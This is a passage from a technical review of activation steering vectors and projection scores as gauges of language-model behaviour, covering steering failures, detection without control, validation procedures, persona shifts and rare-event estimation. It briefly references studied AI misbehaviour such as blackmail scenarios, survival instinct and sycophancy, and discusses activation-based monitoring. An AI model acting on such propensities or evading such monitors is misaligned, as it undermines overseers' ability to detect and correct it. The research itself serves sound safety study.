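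Some of the variation came from the answer letters. Steering worked better when the target answer was B in a set about accepting correction, and when it was A in a set about self-awareness. Balancing the letters in the examples did not prevent this bias. Correcting for the model's usual preference between A and B would not remove it either, because the bias is in how much the vector changes the answer.

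Braun and colleagues found similar results for Llama-2-7B-Chat on 36 behaviours. Steering shifted the logit difference in the wrong direction on about a third of all test questions, and on between 3% and 50% of the questions for individual behaviours. These shares count shifts of any size, so they don't measure how large the shifts were. Every vector type still had a positive effect on average. For example, if two-thirds of questions gained 1.5 in logit difference and the rest lost 0.6, the average gain would be 0.8. Steering tended to be more reliable for behaviours whose two groups of examples were well separated along the vector.

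The negative effects are evidence against the simplest theory of the score, in which the log-odds are $w\cdot a + c$ with the same weights for every prompt. If that were true, adding the vector could not raise the log-odds for some prompts and lower them for others. Bigelow and colleagues' regular results don't contradict this, because they are averages over many questions. The link between activation and behaviour seems to depend on the prompt, so the same difference in score may correspond to different changes in behaviour for different prompts. One possible reason is that steering has less effect once the model has settled on an answer, as Zur and colleagues' experiment suggested.

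According to *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026), steering vectors at standard strengths had hardly any effect on about a quarter of prompts. Multiplying the vector by 8 almost always shifted the logit difference, but often made the text incoherent or off-topic.

### Detection without control

A vector can also measure propensity accurately but have little or no useful effect when added, just as warming a thermometer does not warm the room. Failed steering therefore does not show that the vector is a poor measure.

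Galeone, Ettorre and colleagues (2026), in *Perfect Detection, Failed Control*, asked Gemma 2-2B-it about real things and about things that do not exist, such as the capital of Norlandia. The model often made up an answer when it should have refused. The researchers tested whether a direction that separates the fake things from the real ones would also make the model refuse. They compared the difference of means at the last prompt token with two directions built from the model's unembedding vectors. One contrasts cautious opening words such as "Unfortunately" with confident ones such as "The", and the other contrasts refusal words such as "cannot" with words such as "Yes".

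| Direction | ROC area, fake against real | Effect of adding it |
|---|---|---|
| Difference of means | 1.00 | Fewer refusals |
| Cautious minus confident words | About 1 | Made-up answers fell from about 70% to 40% |
| Refusing minus complying words | About 0.7 | Refusals rose from 60% to 80% on 20 fake questions |

The difference-of-means vector separated the two kinds of question perfectly, but adding it made the problem worse. The vector was almost perpendicular to the refusal direction, with a cosine similarity of −0.06.

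However, the score perfectly detects whether a question is about something fake, not the model's propensity to refuse it. In a separate set of 115 questions, the unsteered model refused 40% of those about obviously invented things, 13% of those about plausible inventions and none of those about real things. A score that separates fake from real therefore rises with the refusal rate on average, even though adding the vector lowers that rate. A measure of propensity would also have to distinguish the fake questions that the model refused from those it answered, and Galeone and colleagues did not report whether the score could do this.

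Control fails most clearly for the difference of means. On the same 20 questions, the cautious-word direction raised refusals from 60% to 85%, which is one more refusal than the refusal direction produced. A direction made mostly of the cautious-word contrast and partly of the refusal direction also worked on the 115 questions. It raised refusals to 73% for obvious inventions and 60% for plausible ones, and the model wrongly refused only one of 55 real questions.

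The study also found a direction that both detected and steered a behaviour. When asked for data in JSON format, the model always wrapped it in code-block markers. The direction was the difference between the unembedding vectors for an opening brace and for the marker. It separated outputs with markers from those without, and adding it removed the markers every time. But this direction is not a difference of means, and a vector built from activations with and without the markers was nearly perpendicular to it.

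In *Decodable but Not Corrected by Fixed Residual-Stream Linear Steering*, Liu (2026) sampled ten answers from Llama-3.1-8B to each of about 10,000 medical exam questions. Liu calls a long wrong answer "overthinking" if at least six of the ten answers to that question were correct, so the model was likely to get it right but failed this time. A classifier using the activation at the last token distinguished overthinking from other wrong answers with 71.6% accuracy. Always choosing the more common class would give 66.7%, so the signal was real but weak.

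Liu then tried 29 ways of steering the model towards correct answers, on 1,273 questions, and none made a clear difference to accuracy. Across individual questions, the correlation between the probe's confidence and the effect of steering was −0.002. Steering with the same code did change refusals, so a programming error is unlikely to explain the result. The probe's accuracy was weak, so this example is less striking than one with perfect detection, but its labels are closer to propensity than the labels for fake and real things.

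The direction that best classifies activations can be much worse for steering than a difference-of-means vector. In *Controlling Tool Use with Heading-Specific Activation Steering* (2026), a linear probe on Llama-3.1-70B perfectly separated headings that introduce code from headings that introduce reasoning. Steering with the probe's weights left average tool use at 1.24, whereas steering with the difference-of-means vector reduced it to 0.24.

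*Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) offers an explanation for such gaps. It used sparse autoencoders to split activations into features, and compared the features that a probe relied on with those that influenced the model's output. Removing features in both groups often reversed the output. Removing features that only the probe relied on changed the probe's reading but not the model's behaviour. Such features can still be useful for forecasting if they keep occurring together with the real causes, but they may stop doing so on new prompts.

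### Backtracking in two related models

Reasoning models often backtrack, which means they abandon one approach and try another, typically after writing "Wait". The same backtracking direction has very different effects in two models.

In *Understanding Reasoning in Thinking Language Models via Steering Vectors*, Venhoff, Arcuschin and colleagues (2025) built vectors for backtracking, expressing uncertainty, testing examples and adding knowledge in small models that DeepSeek had trained on the output of its R1 reasoning model. GPT-4o labelled the passages in 500 responses, and the researchers subtracted the overall mean activation from the mean for each behaviour. With equal weighting, the resulting vector differs from the usual difference-of-means vector only in length. On 50 new tasks, adding the vectors increased backtracking, expressions of uncertainty and example testing, and subtracting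 them reduced these behaviours.

The passages included the text of the behaviour itself and the token just before it, so these vectors could be detection features. In *Reasoning-Finetuning Repurposes Latent Representations in Base Models*, Ward, Lin and colleagues (2025) instead recorded activations before the behaviour. According to a shorter post by Ward and colleagues, their five-token window began 12 tokens before the backtracking sentence and usually included the start of the previous sentence. They recorded the activations from the base model, Llama-3.1-8B, while it processed text written by a reasoning model. The base model had not had the reasoning training that produced DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Llama-8B.

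Adding this vector to the reasoning model made "wait" and "hmm" much more frequent, but adding it to the base model did not induce backtracking. A second vector, built from the reasoning model's own activations, had a cosine similarity of about 0.74 with the first and also did not induce backtracking in the base model.

The two models therefore have similar vectors $v$ but different propensities, because reasoning training changed the weights $w$ that connect activations to behaviour. The same score can mean different things before and after further training, even if the vector hardly changes. The base model's activations also carry some information about where a different model is likely to backtrack, presumably because the text gives signs of it.

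The vector was a poor measure even in the reasoning model that it steered well. When Ward and colleagues projected activations onto it, scores were positive at many tokens throughout the response and did not clearly follow backtracking. The direction was sometimes present when the model did not backtrack and sometimes absent when it did, even though the vector came from text before the behaviour, which should favour a feature that predicts it. This evidence comes from example responses, and a comparison with resampled rates might still find a moderate correlation.

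Ward and colleagues suspect that several signals trigger backtracking together, which would explain why the vector steers backtracking better than it measures the propensity for it. If the log-odds of backtracking were the sum of five independent signals that vary equally, adding enough of any one signal could make backtracking almost certain. But that signal's natural level would have a correlation of only 0.45 with the log-odds, because the other four signals account for the rest of the variation.

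### What steering adds, and the controls it needs

Because steering leaves the prompts unchanged, it helps most when a correlation might come entirely from the prompts, as in Sofroniew and colleagues' blackmail scenarios. Walsh and Barkett therefore treat reading and steering together as a stricter test than either one alone. Researchers still have to show that the steering effect comes from this particular direction and that the steered model produces sensible text.

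Steering experiments need a control that adds random vectors of the same length as the steering vector. Ward and colleagues found that random noise also made the model write "Wait" more often, though the increase was much smaller than with their vector. Galeone and colleagues added 100 random directions in their experiment with code-block markers, and none removed the markers.

Yang, Jiang and colleagues (2026), in *Does Steering Break Your Model?*, use a control that resembles the real vector more than a purely random vector does. They split the training examples into two groups at random and subtract one group's mean from the other's. The resulting vector contains the ordinary variation between the texts but no systematic difference in the behaviour. A purely random vector mostly points in directions along which activations vary little. The vector from the random split is usually shorter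 than the real one, so an experimenter should scale it to the same length before comparing their effects.

Testing several strengths, both positive and negative, reduces the risk of being misled by a single test. The code-block markers were always present below a strength of 2.5 and always absent above 3.5, so a single test at 2 would have suggested that the direction had no effect. Subtracting the vector should normally reduce the behaviour, at least at small strengths. In Walsh and Barkett's betting experiment, however, adding and subtracting the vector both raised the average bet, which looks more like a general disturbance than control of a preference.

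The experimenter must also check that the steered responses are coherent and relevant. A judge that checks only for compliance with a harmful request will count gibberish as non-compliance, so damage to the model will look like a higher propensity to refuse. The judge should therefore put incoherent or irrelevant responses in a separate category. Yang and colleagues compared 23 methods on two Gemma models and found that stronger effects generally came with more side effects. When they used prompts in languages other than the one used to build the vectors, the target effect often persisted, but relevance and fluency declined more. Experimenters should therefore check quality on the kind of prompts for which they want to measure propensity.

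With resampled rates for the unsteered prompts, an experimenter can directly test whether a vector that steers a behaviour also measures propensity for it. The test compares the change in log-odds when steering raises the score by one unit with the average difference in log-odds between unsteered prompts whose scores differ by one unit. Close agreement would support using the score as a measure, though it would not prove that the vector is the direction the model uses. If the difference between unsteered prompts is close to zero, the score gives little information about propensity, even though the vector may steer the model very well.

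## When can the score be trusted, and how should it be checked?

A projection score is most likely to be reliable when the examples with and without the behaviour lie far apart along the vector, relative to the spread within each group. Researchers have mainly tested whether this separation predicts successful steering or detection of the behaviour in finished answers, so anyone using the score to measure propensity still has to compare it with how often the behaviour appears in repeated samples on new prompts.

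### Agreement and separation in the training examples

*Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* identifies two properties of the training activations that predict how well a vector steers, based on tests with 36 multiple-choice data sets and Llama 2-7B-Chat. Directional agreement is the average cosine similarity between the vector and the activation differences within individual pairs of examples. D-prime is the distance between the two groups' mean scores relative to the spread of the scores. Data sets with higher values showed larger steering effects and had fewer questions on which steering had the opposite of the intended effect.

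The data sets differed mainly in how much the individual differences cancelled out when averaged. A typical difference was about twice as long as the vector where steering worked best, and more than four times as long where it worked worst. If all the differences in a set had the same length, their average cosine similarity with the vector would be about 0.5 in the first case and less than 0.25 in the second.

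Agreement can be high even when the score is nearly useless for comparing prompts. Suppose the example with the behaviour always scores exactly 1 higher than its partner, but the question shifts both scores by an amount with a standard deviation of 5. Agreement between the differences could be perfect, but d-prime would be only 0.2. The score would always identify the right member of a pair, but it would give almost no information about which of two different questions is more likely to produce the behaviour. D-prime is therefore more relevant than agreement for measuring propensity across prompts.

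Bhattarai and Alhanai (2026), in *Signatures of Steerability in Activation Space of Language Models*, extended the analysis to six models from the Qwen, Gemma and Llama families and 38 multiple-choice data sets. Their best predictor was a signal-to-noise ratio,

$$\text{SNR} = \frac{\lVert v\rVert^2}{\operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_+) + \operatorname{Tr}(\Sigma_-)},$$

where the denominator adds up the variance of every entry of the activations within each group. It correlated with steerability at 0.76 overall, and at 0.69 to 0.82 in individual models. Controlling for the data set or the layer barely changed the result.

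To find out why, Bhattarai and Alhanai created artificial activations from a known behaviour direction and a random selection of other features. The signal-to-noise ratio had a rank correlation of 0.91 with how closely the difference of means matched the known direction. Good separation may predict steering because it indicates that averaging has recovered the right direction. But they built the artificial data around a single correct direction, and a real behaviour may not have one.

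Both studies also added each vector at its natural length, so a longer vector pushed the activations further. Data sets with a lot of cancellation have short vectors, which would steer less for that reason alone. This probably explains part of the correlation between separation and steerability.

D-prime is more suitable than the signal-to-noise ratio for judging a score, because the ratio includes variation that does not affect the projection. For example, if a vector has length 3 and activations have a variance of 1 in each of 100 independent directions, the ratio is 9/200, or 0.045, which looks poor, but the d-prime along the vector is 3, which is good.

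### Does separation predict correct readings?

Hundia, Goyal and colleagues (2026), in *Sweep Less, Steer More*, tested the scores of individual outputs. They steered three models of 8 to 9 billion parameters on five sets of multiple-choice questions and recorded the answers. They then ran each model, without steering, on each question and its recorded answer, and checked whether the projection at the answer was positive when the answer showed the behaviour. They measured agreement with the Matthews correlation coefficient, which is 1 when the sign is always right and about 0 when it is no better than chance.

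| Behaviours | Highest training d-prime | Agreement on new questions |
|---|---|---|
| Short-sightedness, accepting correction, hallucination | 5.0 to 10.0 | 0.92 to 1.00 |
| Survival instinct, sycophancy | 1.7 to 2.5 | −0.07 to 0.30 |

The poor results are worse than expected from the training examples. If the scores are bell-shaped and the groups are the same size, a d-prime of 1.7 should give an agreement of about 0.6. Unequal groups would lower this somewhat, but probably not to 0.3.

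One possible reason is that Hundia and colleagues calculated d-prime on the same examples they used to build the vector, which makes it too high. Even two groups drawn at random from the same texts have slightly different means, and the vector points along that accidental difference. If activations vary equally in $k$ independent directions and each group has $n$ examples, the d-prime of such a meaningless vector is about $\sqrt{2k/n}$. For 100 directions and 128 examples per group, this is 1.25. An experimenter should calculate d-prime on examples that were not used to build the vector, or compare it with the d-prime from random splits of the training data.

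The good results concern answers that were already in the text, so they show only that a well-separated vector can work well as a detection feature.

In open-ended text, agreement was inconsistent even when separation was excellent. Hundia and colleagues built one kind of vector at the last prompt token, using system prompts to encourage or discourage the behaviour. The highest d-prime values for these vectors were between 5 and 29. But when they projected the last token of each finished response onto the vector, agreement in tests where the responses included both outcomes ranged from −0.06 to 0.47. With about 30 responses per test, chance alone could produce values up to about 0.36.

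Hundia and colleagues attribute this failure to taking the vector from the end of the prompt but the activations from the end of the response. A misplaced midpoint may also have contributed. It could put every response on the same side even if the scores ranked the responses correctly, which would explain why several of the agreement values are exactly zero. In either case, a high training d-prime did not guarantee correct readings elsewhere in the text, so a d-prime of 5 is not a general threshold for trusting the score.

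### A contrary result on 50 behaviours

Bas and Novak (2025), in *Steering Latent Traits, Not Learned Facts*, found no useful link between separation and steering. They built vectors in Llama 3.1 8B for 50 behaviours, including personality traits, deception, punctuation habits and impersonations of public figures. The correlation between separation and the average trait score of steered responses was −0.045. With 50 behaviours, the 95% confidence interval runs from about −0.32 to 0.24, so sampling error alone does not explain the disagreement with Bhattarai and Alhanai's 0.76.

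Different definitions of separation could account for much of the conflict. Bas and Novak used the raw difference, without dividing it by the spread within each group. Suppose one behaviour has a difference of 10 and a spread of 10, while another has a difference of 3 and a spread of 1. The first has the larger raw difference, but its d-prime is 1, compared with 3 for the second.

It is also unclear what the raw difference measures. Bas and Novak describe it once as the difference in mean activation between positive and negative examples, but elsewhere as the difference in judged trait scores between those examples. If it came from judged scores, the result would not concern activations, so it would not contradict the other studies.

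If it did come from activations, the missing division is probably not the whole explanation. All 50 vectors came from the same layer of one model, so the spread may not have differed enough between behaviours to erase a strong relationship. Bas and Novak also measured a different outcome, the level of a trait after steering, without subtracting its level before. A model that is agreeable by default would get a high score for agreeableness even if the vector did nothing. They tested steering strengths from 1 to 20, and the strongest settings destroyed the text. Averaging over such settings would hide the effect of a vector that worked well at moderate strength.

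Separation can be informative even when the text is open-ended. Hundia and colleagues used d-prime to choose a layer for steering open-ended responses. With vectors averaged over whole responses, the layer with the highest d-prime gave a median of 89% of the best achievable improvement. But they compared layers for one behaviour, whereas Bas and Novak compared behaviours. To settle the conflict, someone would have to calculate d-prime for the 50 behaviours and compare it with the *gain* in each trait at the strongest steering that leaves the text coherent.

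### When the model adopts another persona

Researchers usually build a vector while the model is acting as its default assistant. *Personas Seem to Shape How Models Represent Behaviours* rebuilt trait vectors under other personas and found consistent differences between them, which were accompanied by differences in steering and probe performance. A vector built from the default assistant may therefore measure a trait poorly when the model is playing a character, and monitoring is especially important in that situation.

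*The Assistant Axis* (2026) reports that models can drift away from the default persona in some kinds of natural conversation, even without a deliberate role-play prompt.

A change of persona can shift every score by the same amount, such as 1.5. The ranking of prompts then stays correct but the midpoint is wrong, and an experimenter can fix this by measuring a few resampled rates under the new persona. A change of persona can also rotate the behaviour's direction, which makes scores from the old direction less informative. With equal noise in all directions, a cosine similarity of 0.5 between the old and new directions would halve d-prime, for example from 3 to 1.5, and adjusting the midpoint could not restore it.

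Some information does survive a change of persona. In *Probing Persona-Dependent Preferences in Language Models*, Gilg, Beckmann and colleagues (2026) had Gemma-3-27B choose repeatedly between pairs of tasks and calculated from its choices how much it preferred each one. They fitted a linear probe to predict these preferences from activations at the end of the task prompt. For the default assistant, the probe's predictions correlated with the preferences at 0.87 on new tasks.

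The researchers then applied the same probe to the model under an "evil" persona, whose preferences correlated at −0.15 with those of the assistant. If the probe had still been predicting the assistant's preferences, its predictions should have correlated at about −0.15 with the evil persona's preferences. They correlated at 0.24, so the probe picked up something that the two personas share. But its predictions accounted for only 6% of the variance in the evil persona's preferences, compared with 75% for the default assistant. Although this was a fitted probe and it measured preferences, the result suggests that a score for one persona can retain some validity under another and still be far too weak to rely on.

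### A validation procedure

The test below compares a score with resampled rates, including among prefixes of the same prompt. All its numbers are invented.

An experimenter collects 60 prompts that were not used to build the vector. The model writes five responses to each prompt, and the experimenter cuts each response at the end of a sentence before the behaviour appears. This gives 300 prefixes. The model then writes 50 continuations of each prefix, 15,000 in all, and a judge labels whether each continuation shows the behaviour. For a prefix with a propensity of 0.5, the measured rate has a standard error of 0.07. The experimenter also records the projection score at the last token of each prefix.

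The next step converts scores into rates. Logistic regression fits two constants in

$$\log\frac{p}{1-p} = \alpha + \beta s.$$

With $\alpha = -0.4$ and $\beta = 1.2$, a score of 1 corresponds to a propensity of 0.69 and a score of −1 to 0.17. As long as $\beta$ is positive, this calibration keeps the prefixes in the same order, so it can't fix a bad ranking, but it is still needed to turn the score into a probability.

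The experimenter holds out whole prompts for testing. The 60 prompts are split into six groups of ten. In each of six rounds, the experimenter chooses the layer and fits the constants on five groups, then predicts the rates for the sixth. If prefixes of the same prompt appeared in both the fitting and test data, a method with many adjustable weights, such as a fitted probe or a text classifier, could identify the prompt and reproduce its average rate. A calibrated score with two constants can hardly do this, so holding out whole prompts makes the comparison between the methods fairer. Holding out whole topics is a stricter test. When Gilg and colleagues did this, their probe's correlation fell only from 0.87 to 0.83.

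To check calibration, the experimenter groups the held-out prefixes by predicted rate. For prefixes with predictions between 0.6 and 0.8, the measured rates should average about 0.7.

The experimenter then calculates the correlation between predicted and measured rates twice, once over all 300 prefixes and once after subtracting each prompt's average from both. The second figure shows whether the score can distinguish prefixes of the same prompt. Three baselines put both figures in context:

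- A text classifier reads the same prefixes and learns from the same resampled rates. If it does as well as the score, the activations may add nothing to what the text reveals.
- A second language model processes the same prefixes, and the experimenter builds and calibrates a vector from its activations in the same way. Zur and colleagues used Gemma as this kind of control.
- Many random vectors show what correlations arise without any connection to the behaviour. As in steering experiments, vectors from random splits of the training examples are the better choice.

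Gilg and colleagues' experiment shows how a text baseline can help. They compared activations for harmful and harmless tasks, each followed by a response that carried it out. On average, their probe scored harmful tasks 4.5 points lower than harmless ones under the default persona, but 1.2 points higher under the evil persona. A probe on a separate text-embedding model, given the same conversations, still scored harmful tasks lower under the evil persona. The reversal therefore seems to reflect the model's own state and not just the words of the conversation.

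In the invented example, the experimenter tests two vectors for the same behaviour.

| Method | Correlation over all prefixes | Correlation within prompts |
|---|---|---|
| Vector A | 0.70 | 0.55 |
| Vector B | 0.67 | 0.05 |
| Text classifier | 0.62 | 0.30 |
| Second model's vector | 0.58 | 0.25 |
| Random vectors (95% fall below) | 0.25 | 0.13 |

Vector A passes because its correlation within prompts is well above all three baselines, with a 95% confidence interval of roughly 0.46 to 0.63. (The experimenter should calculate such intervals by resampling whole prompts, since prefixes of one prompt are not independent.) Sampling noise explains little of the gap between this correlation and 1. If the variance of the measured rates within prompts is 0.024 and sampling error contributes 0.003 of it, a perfect score could be expected to reach a correlation of 0.94.

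Vector B fails, although its overall correlation is almost the same as vector A's. It predicts each prompt's average rate very well, perhaps because it varies with the topic, but its scores don't show which of two responses to the same prompt is more likely to lead to the behaviour. The overall prediction error would not reveal this, because it would typically be about 0.18 for B and 0.17 for A, compared with 0.24 for always predicting the overall average rate.

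Whether B's failure matters depends on how B is used. B could still help a researcher decide which prompts to resample, but it could not be used to monitor a response as the model writes it. The researcher should therefore decide, before seeing the results, which correlation matters and how large it has to be.

Passing the test is a reason to trust the score only on prefixes like those tested. The score needs another check if the model is given a new persona or trained further. If only the midpoint has moved, that check can be smaller, and the experimenter can keep $\beta$ and refit $\alpha$ from a few dozen prefixes.

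### When to use a fitted probe instead

The same data can show whether a fitted probe would do better than the vector. A probe should replace the vector if it predicts rates more accurately within held-out prompts and keeps this advantage on topics absent from its training data. It is most likely to help when unequal noise along the vector hides a real signal, but it can't recover information that the activation does not contain.

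Higher accuracy on the training examples is not a reason to switch from the difference-of-means vector to a linear discriminant. *Understanding Unreliability of Steering Vectors in Language Models* fitted a discriminant to 1,000 activations with 4,096 entries each, then projected the same activations onto it. For some behaviours, the groups overlapped along the difference-of-means vector but separated completely along the discriminant. With more entries than examples, however, a linear classifier can almost always separate any two groups perfectly, even if the labels are random. The complete separation therefore doesn't show that the discriminant would work better on new prompts.

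A freely fitted probe needs many different prompts. Gilg and colleagues used 4,000 tasks to fit theirs and another 1,000 to choose the strength of regularisation. The 300 prefixes in the invented example come from only 60 prompts, which are enough to calibrate a score but probably too few to fit thousands of weights without strong regularisation.

The experimenter can use a direction between the plain difference of means and the linear discriminant. The constant $\lambda$ in Sadeghi and Becker's formula from earlier controls the balance, and a larger $\lambda$ keeps the direction closer to the difference of means. By choosing $\lambda$ on held-out prompts, the experimenter applies only as much correction as the data support. If a very large $\lambda$ works best, the plain vector was the right choice. The plain vector is also the safer default when there are few labelled prompts or when the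 texts in deployment will differ from those in the test.

### Does calibration carry over to rare behaviour?

A calibration that fits common behaviour can be badly wrong for rare behaviour, because the prediction error caused by a slightly wrong slope grows with distance from the data. In the invented example, the fitted slope was 1.2, and the line would still look right in the middle of the range if the true slope were 1.0.

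| Score | Propensity with slope 1.2 | Propensity with slope 1.0 |
|---|---|---|
| −1.0 | 0.17 | 0.20 |
| −5.4 | 0.0010 | 0.0030 |

The difference at −1.0 is smaller than the standard error from 50 continuations. At −5.4, the true propensity is three times the predicted one. Fifty continuations are also too few to detect this error, because a prefix with a propensity of 0.001 produces no cases 95% of the time and one with a propensity of 0.003 produces none 86% of the time. The relationship may also be nonlinear outside the tested range, in which case even a perfect estimate of the slope would not help.

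No published work appears to test whether projection scores calibrated on common behaviour predict rare behaviour. The closest evidence comes from Jones and colleagues, who used up to 1,000 prompts to forecast the highest propensity among 10,000 to 90,000 prompts. One method fitted a bell curve to the transformed propensities of all the prompts in the smaller set. The other fitted a straight line to the ten highest and extended it. The bell curve underestimated the highest propensity 72% of the time, while the straight line did so 34% of the time.

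Their experiment did not involve activations, but the same problem could affect a calibrated score. A curve fitted to all the data mainly reflects ordinary prefixes and may be wrong at the extremes. An experimenter who cares about rare behaviour should include prefixes with very low propensities in the calibration and take many more samples from them.

Such data may be impossible to get for the rarest events. Parulekar and Liu (2026), in *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation*, estimated how often random inputs would make a given token the top choice of a small transformer. The probabilities ranged from 1 in 100,000 to 1 in a billion. They object that an earlier evaluation corrected each method's estimates using the true probabilities, which nobody would know in deployment.

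Parulekar and Liu also found that an activation-based method can have a consistent bias. An existing method splits each activation into two components and recombines components from different inputs as if they were independent, which produces many artificial activations from a few real ones. It tended to overestimate the probability of rare events. Their alternative makes a different assumption about how activations are distributed, and was often less biased. The older method could still score better when the evaluation penalised underestimates heavily, so someone checking for catastrophic failures might reasonably prefer it. In other uses, too many false alarms would be a problem.

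Ordinary measures of error are unsuitable because they can be low even when the estimates miss the behaviour entirely. If every propensity is 0.001, always predicting zero gives an average error of only 0.001. Measures that use the logarithm of the estimate detect this failure but become infinite when an estimate is zero. Parulekar and Liu propose a measure that stays finite and lets the user decide how much worse an underestimate is than an overestimate.

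A safer use of activations is to choose which partial responses to sample from, while still estimating the propensity by counting outcomes. Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) do this in *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*. They pause many partial responses at intervals and group those with similar activations, then copy responses in sparse groups and discard some in crowded ones. Each response carries a weight, and the copying and discarding leave each group's total weight unchanged.

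For example, suppose 100 partial responses each have a weight of 0.01, and five of them form a small group. The method replaces these five with 50 copies that share their total weight of 0.05, so each copy has a weight of 0.001. It reduces the other 95 to 50 responses with a weight of 0.019 each. If three of the 50 copies go on to show the behaviour and no other response does, the estimated propensity is 0.003.

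Liu and colleagues prove that this estimate is unbiased however the method forms the groups, so a poor internal signal only makes it less precise. A poor calibration, however, would give wrong probabilities with no sign of the error.

The precision depends heavily on the signal used for grouping. In one test, a small story-writing model had a probability of about 1 in 80,000 of producing a toxic story from a given opening. Grouping by activations early in the story and by a toxicity score later was about twice as efficient as ordinary sampling. Grouping by the toxicity score alone was less than half as efficient as ordinary sampling, and random grouping was worse still. Liu and colleagues point out that the toxicity score mainly measures what the text already contains, so it is of little use early in the story. The activations apparently also contained a feature that predicts what comes later.

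They grouped whole activations rather than projections onto a difference-of-means vector, but a projection score could serve the same purpose. Even with the better grouping, the estimates from separate runs had a standard deviation larger than the probability itself, so an experimenter should average several runs and report how much they differ.
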